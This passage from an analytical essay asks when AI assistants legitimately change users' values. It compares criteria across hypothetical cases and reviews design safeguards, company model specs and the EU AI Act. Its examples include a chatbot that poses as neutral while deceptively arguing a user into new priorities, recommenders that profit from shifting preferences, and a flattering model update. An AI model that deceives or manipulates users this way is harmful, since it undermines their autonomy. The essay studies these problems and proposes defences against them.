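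Self-direction also explains why preventing a change can be wrong. Suppose a man asks an assistant to suggest a hobby, and it picks whatever best fits the values in his profile. The suggestions may all be good, but he will never come across an activity that would have taught him to value something new. Ammann worries that this gets worse when people write their values down in simple terms, because they then pay less attention to whatever the description leaves out. Students who focus on their grades may stop noticing whether they are curious. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that each person must discover their own values, so even a well-meaning AI can disempower someone by substituting its judgement for theirs. They accept that deference can be reasonable, as when people defer to doctors and mentors.

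### The same cases under every criterion

The criteria are easier to compare on a fixed set of cases. The details matter, so each case needs a particular story:

- **Brain injury:** A car accident damages a man's brain. He stops caring about other people and is content with that.
- **Addictive drug:** A woman tries an opioid, knowing that it is addictive. A year later she cares about it more than anything else and wishes she didn't.
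- **University:** A student spends three years arguing with teachers and classmates and comes to care less about tradition.
- **Parenthood:** A couple choose to have a child, and their family becomes more important to them than their careers.
- **Religious conversion:** Brenda, the atheist in Pettigrew's example, finds God after days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*.
- **Engagement-driven feed:** An app shows a man whatever keeps him watching, mostly videos about rich people, and he gradually comes to prize wealth.
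- **Persuasive chatbot:** A chatbot poses as neutral but gives a woman sound, one-sided arguments for putting loyalty before honesty. She adopts this priority.
- **Neutral-seeming chatbot:** A chatbot recommends nothing, and its developers don't want it to promote any value. Over many conversations, a woman still becomes more ambitious.

The last two cases involve a hypothetical lasting change in broad values, which goes beyond what Teng and colleagues or Rahman and colleagues found. In the table, "yes" means the change meets the criterion.

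| Criterion | Brain injury | Drug | University | Parenthood | Conversion | Feed | Persuasive chatbot | Neutral-seeming chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent beforehand | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Approval afterwards | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approval on reflection | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
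| Change through reasons | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| No deception | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Awareness | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reversibility | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A history the person would not reject | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| Self-direction | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

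Some of these entries are debatable. "Partly" in the first row means that people chose the activity and knew it might change their values, but couldn't know what the new values would be like. The row on history uses Christman's account. On Mele's account, the brain injury would clearly fail because it bypassed the man's judgement.

The criteria agree most about university, the only case without a "no". They also largely agree about the drug, which fails six of the nine criteria, but that verdict depends on the woman's unhappiness. Callard discusses Harry Frankfurt's distinction between an unwilling addict, who rejects the craving, and a willing one, who approves of it. If the woman were a willing addict, the drug would pass the test of approval afterwards, as the brain injury does. The remaining objections would mostly be about how the drug works.

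The criteria split most evenly over the feed and the persuasive chatbot. The feed meets three and fails three, and the chatbot meets three and fails four. Reversibility counts in favour of the chatbot and against having a child, the opposite of how most people would judge them. The chatbot also passes the test of reasons, because its arguments were sound. It fails on deception and awareness, and most people would probably object mainly to the deception. If it had said openly that it would argue for loyalty, it would have been much like a friend with strong opinions.

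Christman's test comes closest to ordinary judgement, since it accepts changes caused by university, parenthood and conversion and rejects those caused by the drug and the persuasive chatbot. It does so partly by relying on the person to judge which influences are objectionable. To predict whether the woman would reject her history with the chatbot, we have to guess which parts of it would bother her, and the deception might well be one of them.

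Requiring a change to meet every criterion would be too strict, because even university only partly meets three of them. A more promising combination would reject any change caused by deception or by bypassing someone's judgement, unless the person knowingly agreed to that method. This rule permits the antidepressant and rejects the brain injury, the persuasive chatbot and Beth's brainwashing. It probably rejects the drug too, because the woman agreed to take a risk but did not agree to become addicted. Alice's case depends on whether her assistant gave her good reasons to worry less or just made her feel better.

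The rule is less helpful with conversion. Brenda would say that she finally saw the truth, while a friend who is still an atheist might say that exhaustion and great art had overwhelmed her judgement. Whether anything bypassed her judgement depends on which of them is right, so a neutral description of the process can't settle the question. An assistant can still reasonably accept her conversion as her own, since nobody was trying to bring it about and she remains free to reconsider.

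None of the criteria works well for the feed or the neutral-seeming chatbot. Each was designed for a fairly distinct event, such as an operation, an argument or a lie, but the feed and the chatbot change values through hundreds of small influences that would be harmless on their own. The man with the feed chose to open the app every day and could have closed it. But he didn't know the videos were affecting his values, so he had no particular reason to stop, and his freedom to leave did little to protect him.

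The woman who talked to the neutral-seeming chatbot has even less reason to complain. Nobody deceived her or tried to change her, and some of the considerations it raised may have been good ones. A different assistant might have left her with different priorities, but so might different friends, and one could reasonably conclude that her change is as legitimate as those that friends bring about. But friends influence people in many directions, while one assistant may shift the values of millions of users in the same direction. A society might have good reason to object to that overall result even if every user would accept how their own values changed.

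## What designers of assistants can do

Some precautions work even if people can't agree on which changes in values are legitimate. The simplest is to wait before treating a change as real.

### Asking again after a delay

An assistant that keeps a record of its user's values could follow this procedure:

1. Ask about the user's values at the start of a session, before the conversation can affect the answer.
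2. If the answer differs from the record by more than noise would usually explain, make a note of it but keep the old record.
3. Ask again some weeks later.
4. Update the record only if the second answer agrees with the first.

Suppose Nadia and Omar once rated the importance of their careers at 5 out of 6, but one Monday they both rate it 2. Nadia had an argument with her manager that morning, and Omar's first child was born in the spring.

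| | Record | Monday | Six weeks later | New record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Omar | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

An assistant that updated at once would have spent six weeks advising Nadia as if she barely cared about her job. Under the earlier assumptions about noise, when nothing has changed, a single new answer will differ from the record by more than 1.2 points about 5% of the time, but two new answers will both do so in the same direction only about 1% of the time.* However, an assistant that requires two answers would recognise a true change of 2 points 83% of the time instead of 90%.

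*This assumes that the record is a single answer and that the errors on the three occasions are independent and follow a bell curve.

The main drawback is the delay, because for six weeks the assistant advises Omar by priorities he no longer has. If he has to answer a job offer by Friday, it would do better to tell him what the record contains and ask whether it still applies. OpenAI recommends something similar in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026) gives the example of a user who once asked not to be allowed to order sweets on impulse and now wants a lava cake. The model should ask whether the user intends an exception or would rather wait a little before deciding, instead of simply placing the order or flatly refusing.

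Six weeks may also be too short, because some phases probably last for months. A longer delay would filter out more of them, but it would leave people like Omar with an outdated record for longer.

A more serious objection is that a change can last without being legitimate. If the assistant made Omar less ambitious and the effect persisted, the procedure would accept the change. It would also accept a temporary effect that the assistant renewed in every conversation. If developers score the assistant by the updated record, the assistant can still raise its score by causing a lasting change, though not by causing a passing mood.

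Asking again also corrects only the assistant's notes on a particular user. The preferences that developers use to train the model stay fixed once collected, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* points out.

### Comparing users with how they would have changed anyway

A developer could instead try to estimate how much users would have changed without the system. Carroll and colleagues intended developers to use their simulations this way before releasing a recommender system. If the trained model of users predicts very different preferences under the new recommender than under random recommendations, the developer should investigate. The developer can also retrain the recommender, rewarding it for content that suits users' initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

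The table shows how retraining changed the scores of a recommender that planned ahead. Higher scores mean more engaging content, as judged by each set of preferences.

| Preferences used to judge the content | Trained for engagement alone | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

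Engagement fell by 30%, which Carroll and colleagues call slight but few companies that depend on advertising would accept. The gains in the other two rows are less surprising than they look, because retraining rewarded the recommender for those two measures. They acknowledge that their method will penalise some harmless influence, since no list of safe changes can be complete.

The comparison depends on the baseline, meaning the path a person's values would have taken without the system. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare users with people who could see all the available content and had full control over how their preferences developed. Nobody can collect such data, so the researchers used random recommendations as the baseline. A random baseline wouldn't work for a chat assistant, because random replies would be gibberish.

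Suppose the woman with the job offer gave her career 50% of the weight in her decisions three years ago and gives it 70% now. If she would have reached 60% on her own, the assistant added 10 points. If she would otherwise have talked to an ambitious friend and reached 70%, it added nothing, and if she would have used a rival assistant and reached 75%, it lowered the weight by 5 points. We can't find out by experiment which is true of her, because we can't observe the same three years both with and without the assistant. A randomised trial can estimate the average effect on many users, which is enough to judge a product but not to correct one person's record.

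### Removing the reward for changing values

A developer could leave the baseline rough and focus on ensuring that the assistant gains nothing by changing people. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what one wants for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's values are a good candidate. The developer chooses a default course for the delicate part, then scores each action as if that part had followed the default course, whatever the assistant did.

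In the simplest example, a robot's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts, but someone is standing on the short path beside a river.

| Action | Reward if the person is on the path | Reward if the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Take the short way | None, because the way is blocked | 10 |
| Push the person | 0, and the person falls into the river | None |

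An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and gets a reward of 10. Under the new objective, the developer scores the short way as if the person were still on the path, so the robot gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short way, because it still responds to where the person is. An assistant trained like this could adapt to a user whose values had changed, without having any reason to change those values itself.

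Farquhar and colleagues suggest three defaults: simulating what would happen under a system the developer trusts, assuming a rule for how the delicate part usually develops, or freezing it as it is now. A poor default can make the assistant's advice worse, but it doesn't restore the incentive as long as the assistant's actions can't affect the default. This is an advantage over Carroll's method, where a wrong baseline can make an unwanted change look natural.

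But the required scores are hard to measure. The developer needs to know how the woman's second session would go if the first had changed her circumstances but not her values. No experiment can arrange this, because the same conversation affects both. Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments can't in general identify such effects beyond a single step, so developers would need a simulation or further assumptions.

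Removing a system's incentive to change users' preferences does not stop it from changing them as a side effect. When Farquhar and colleagues tested an objective without this incentive on a simulated recommender, users' preferences drifted more slowly and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. But preferences still drifted, even under random recommendations, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method is therefore safe only if people's values are robust to unintended influence. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly robust because people meet influences from many directions, though this is less reassuring if millions of people consult the same assistant.

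The objective also gives a system no credit for good influence. If a tutor trained this way taught a pupil to love mathematics, it would get no credit for the pleasure she later took in the subject because of that teaching.

### Standards for a role

To apply the role-based standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, a developer would write down what all stakeholders agree a good assistant does, then have raters judge whether each reply meets that description instead of whether they like it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* builds on this work and argues that raters already do something similar when they compare two answers, because they judge which is better as an answer of its kind. That judgment may have little to do with what a later user wants.

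For the woman with the job offer, a standard might require the assistant to ask what she wants and to treat both options fairly. The standard would not change if she became more ambitious, so the assistant would gain nothing by making her so. But this protection disappears if designers use her ratings to judge whether the assistant met the standard.

The main difficulty is reaching an agreement, and companies have so far set the standards themselves. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries in the Model Spec, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. This settles who can overrule whom, but it isn't a negotiation among everyone affected.

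Standards can shape values too. Under a rule that the assistant should ask the woman what she wants, it treats the move as her decision. In a family that expects to decide such things together, this could make self-direction seem normal and conformity seem odd. A rule to consult relatives first would have the opposite effect. A company that applies one standard to all its users could push many of them in the same direction. Users can also influence the standard, because OpenAI plans to keep revising the Model Spec in response to feedback. If its models changed what users expect from an assistant, their feedback might eventually change the standard as well.

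### What companies and the law require

OpenAI published the latest version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America reports that, under the spec, models should approach questions objectively by default. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one based on a guess about what they would like to hear.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on autonomy that allows the model to raise overlooked consequences and help users reflect. The model must not treat its prediction of what someone might eventually decide as a decision they have already made. In the example of Daniel's career, the model may help him work out his values on reflection but may not act on its own estimate of them. *日本時事新聞* adds that models should distinguish what users said from what the model inferred, and should encourage users' relationships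 with other people and not try to replace them.

In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz found these red lines unchanged in the new version.

The rule that comes closest to covering unintended shifts in values is about side effects. 日本時事新聞 explains that a model needs explicit permission before imposing a large burden on users that their request didn't clearly imply. A change in someone's priorities could count as such a burden. But if the change builds up over 300 conversations, no single reply imposes a large burden, and the model can't detect the total change.

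Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* relies more on judgement than on fixed rules. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reported its release on 21 January 2026. The constitution tells Claude not to manipulate people, to support their independent thinking, and to be even-handed on contested political questions by default. Anthropic favours clear rules mainly where errors would be severe, and accepts that relying on judgement makes Claude's behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. This is a drawback when values shift gradually, because such shifts are hard to spot in any one conversation and outsiders have few precise commitments to check.

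Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if the objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the ban applies only if significant harm also results or is reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

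Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a company can break the law without meaning to manipulate anyone, because the effect is enough. But the system must still use one of the banned techniques. The neutral-seeming chatbot that made a woman more ambitious used none, so the ban almost certainly doesn't cover it. The ban more plausibly covers the persuasive chatbot that posed as neutral, because it deceived its user. Even then, a regulator would have to show that she behaved differently as a result, and that putting loyalty before honesty was likely to do her significant harm. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists AI companions designed to be more engaging among the systems unlikely to cause such harm, provided they don't manipulate or deceive.

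The company rules and the Act mainly restrict what an assistant does or how it does it. None of the provisions described here requires developers to check whether users' values have changed.

### Testing for shifts before release

Developers already test whether models follow their rules. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, present tests for OpenAI's models, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the flattering GPT-4o update as an example of the gap between a company's rules and its models' behaviour. But a model could pass every test of its replies and still change users' values, so developers also have to measure users' values to detect this. The assistants in Rahman's experiment briefly changed people's values despite instructions to stay neutral.

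A simulation like the one Carroll and colleagues ran would be an easy first step, but it can make a system look safer than it is. They used a learned model of users to evaluate a recommender trained only for engagement, and estimated its combined score on the three measures at 7.17. Its true score, which they could calculate because they had built the simulated users, was 3.36. The learned model still ranked the retrained recommender higher, so simulations may be more useful for comparing two designs than for declaring one of them safe.

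The next step would be a randomised trial. Volunteers would fill in a values questionnaire, then use the new assistant, the current one or an ordinary search engine for six weeks. They would fill it in again a month after they stopped, so that passing effects could fade. The questionnaire should be part of a survey that appears unrelated to the trial, like the ones Broockman and Kalla used. A real choice, such as how much of a payment to donate, would help show whether any change went beyond the questionnaire answers. Researchers should also check whether people's values became more alike or moved further apart, since the average can stay the same in either case.

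The number of volunteers depends on how small a shift the developer wants to detect.*

| Smallest shift the trial could reliably detect, in standard deviations | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | About 200 |
| 0.1 | About 800 |
| 0.05 | About 3,100 |
| 0.02 | About 20,000 |

*This assumes a correlation of .75 between scores before and after, a 5% significance level, and 80% power for a single value group. Testing all four groups would require more people.*

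A large company can afford a trial with 800 people in each group, but time is a bigger obstacle. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists one new OpenAI model on 26 October 2026 and two more on 17 November, so a company running a trial for more than ten weeks would often replace the model before the trial ended. Companies could reserve full trials for major changes, such as a new memory feature or a new way of training on user ratings.

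To detect slower effects, a company could keep a random group of users on an older version for a year after each major release and compare their values with other users'. This would miss any effect the two versions share, so the company would also need a group that used no assistant. Such people will be harder to find as more people use AI.

Before the trial starts, the developer should decide how large a shift in users' values would delay the release, because a company with a finished product will be tempted to find any result acceptable. A shift wouldn't by itself prove that the assistant had done anything wrong. If users had come to care more about success, researchers could read some of their conversations, with permission, to see whether the assistant had given them new reasons or had just kept repeating the same ones.
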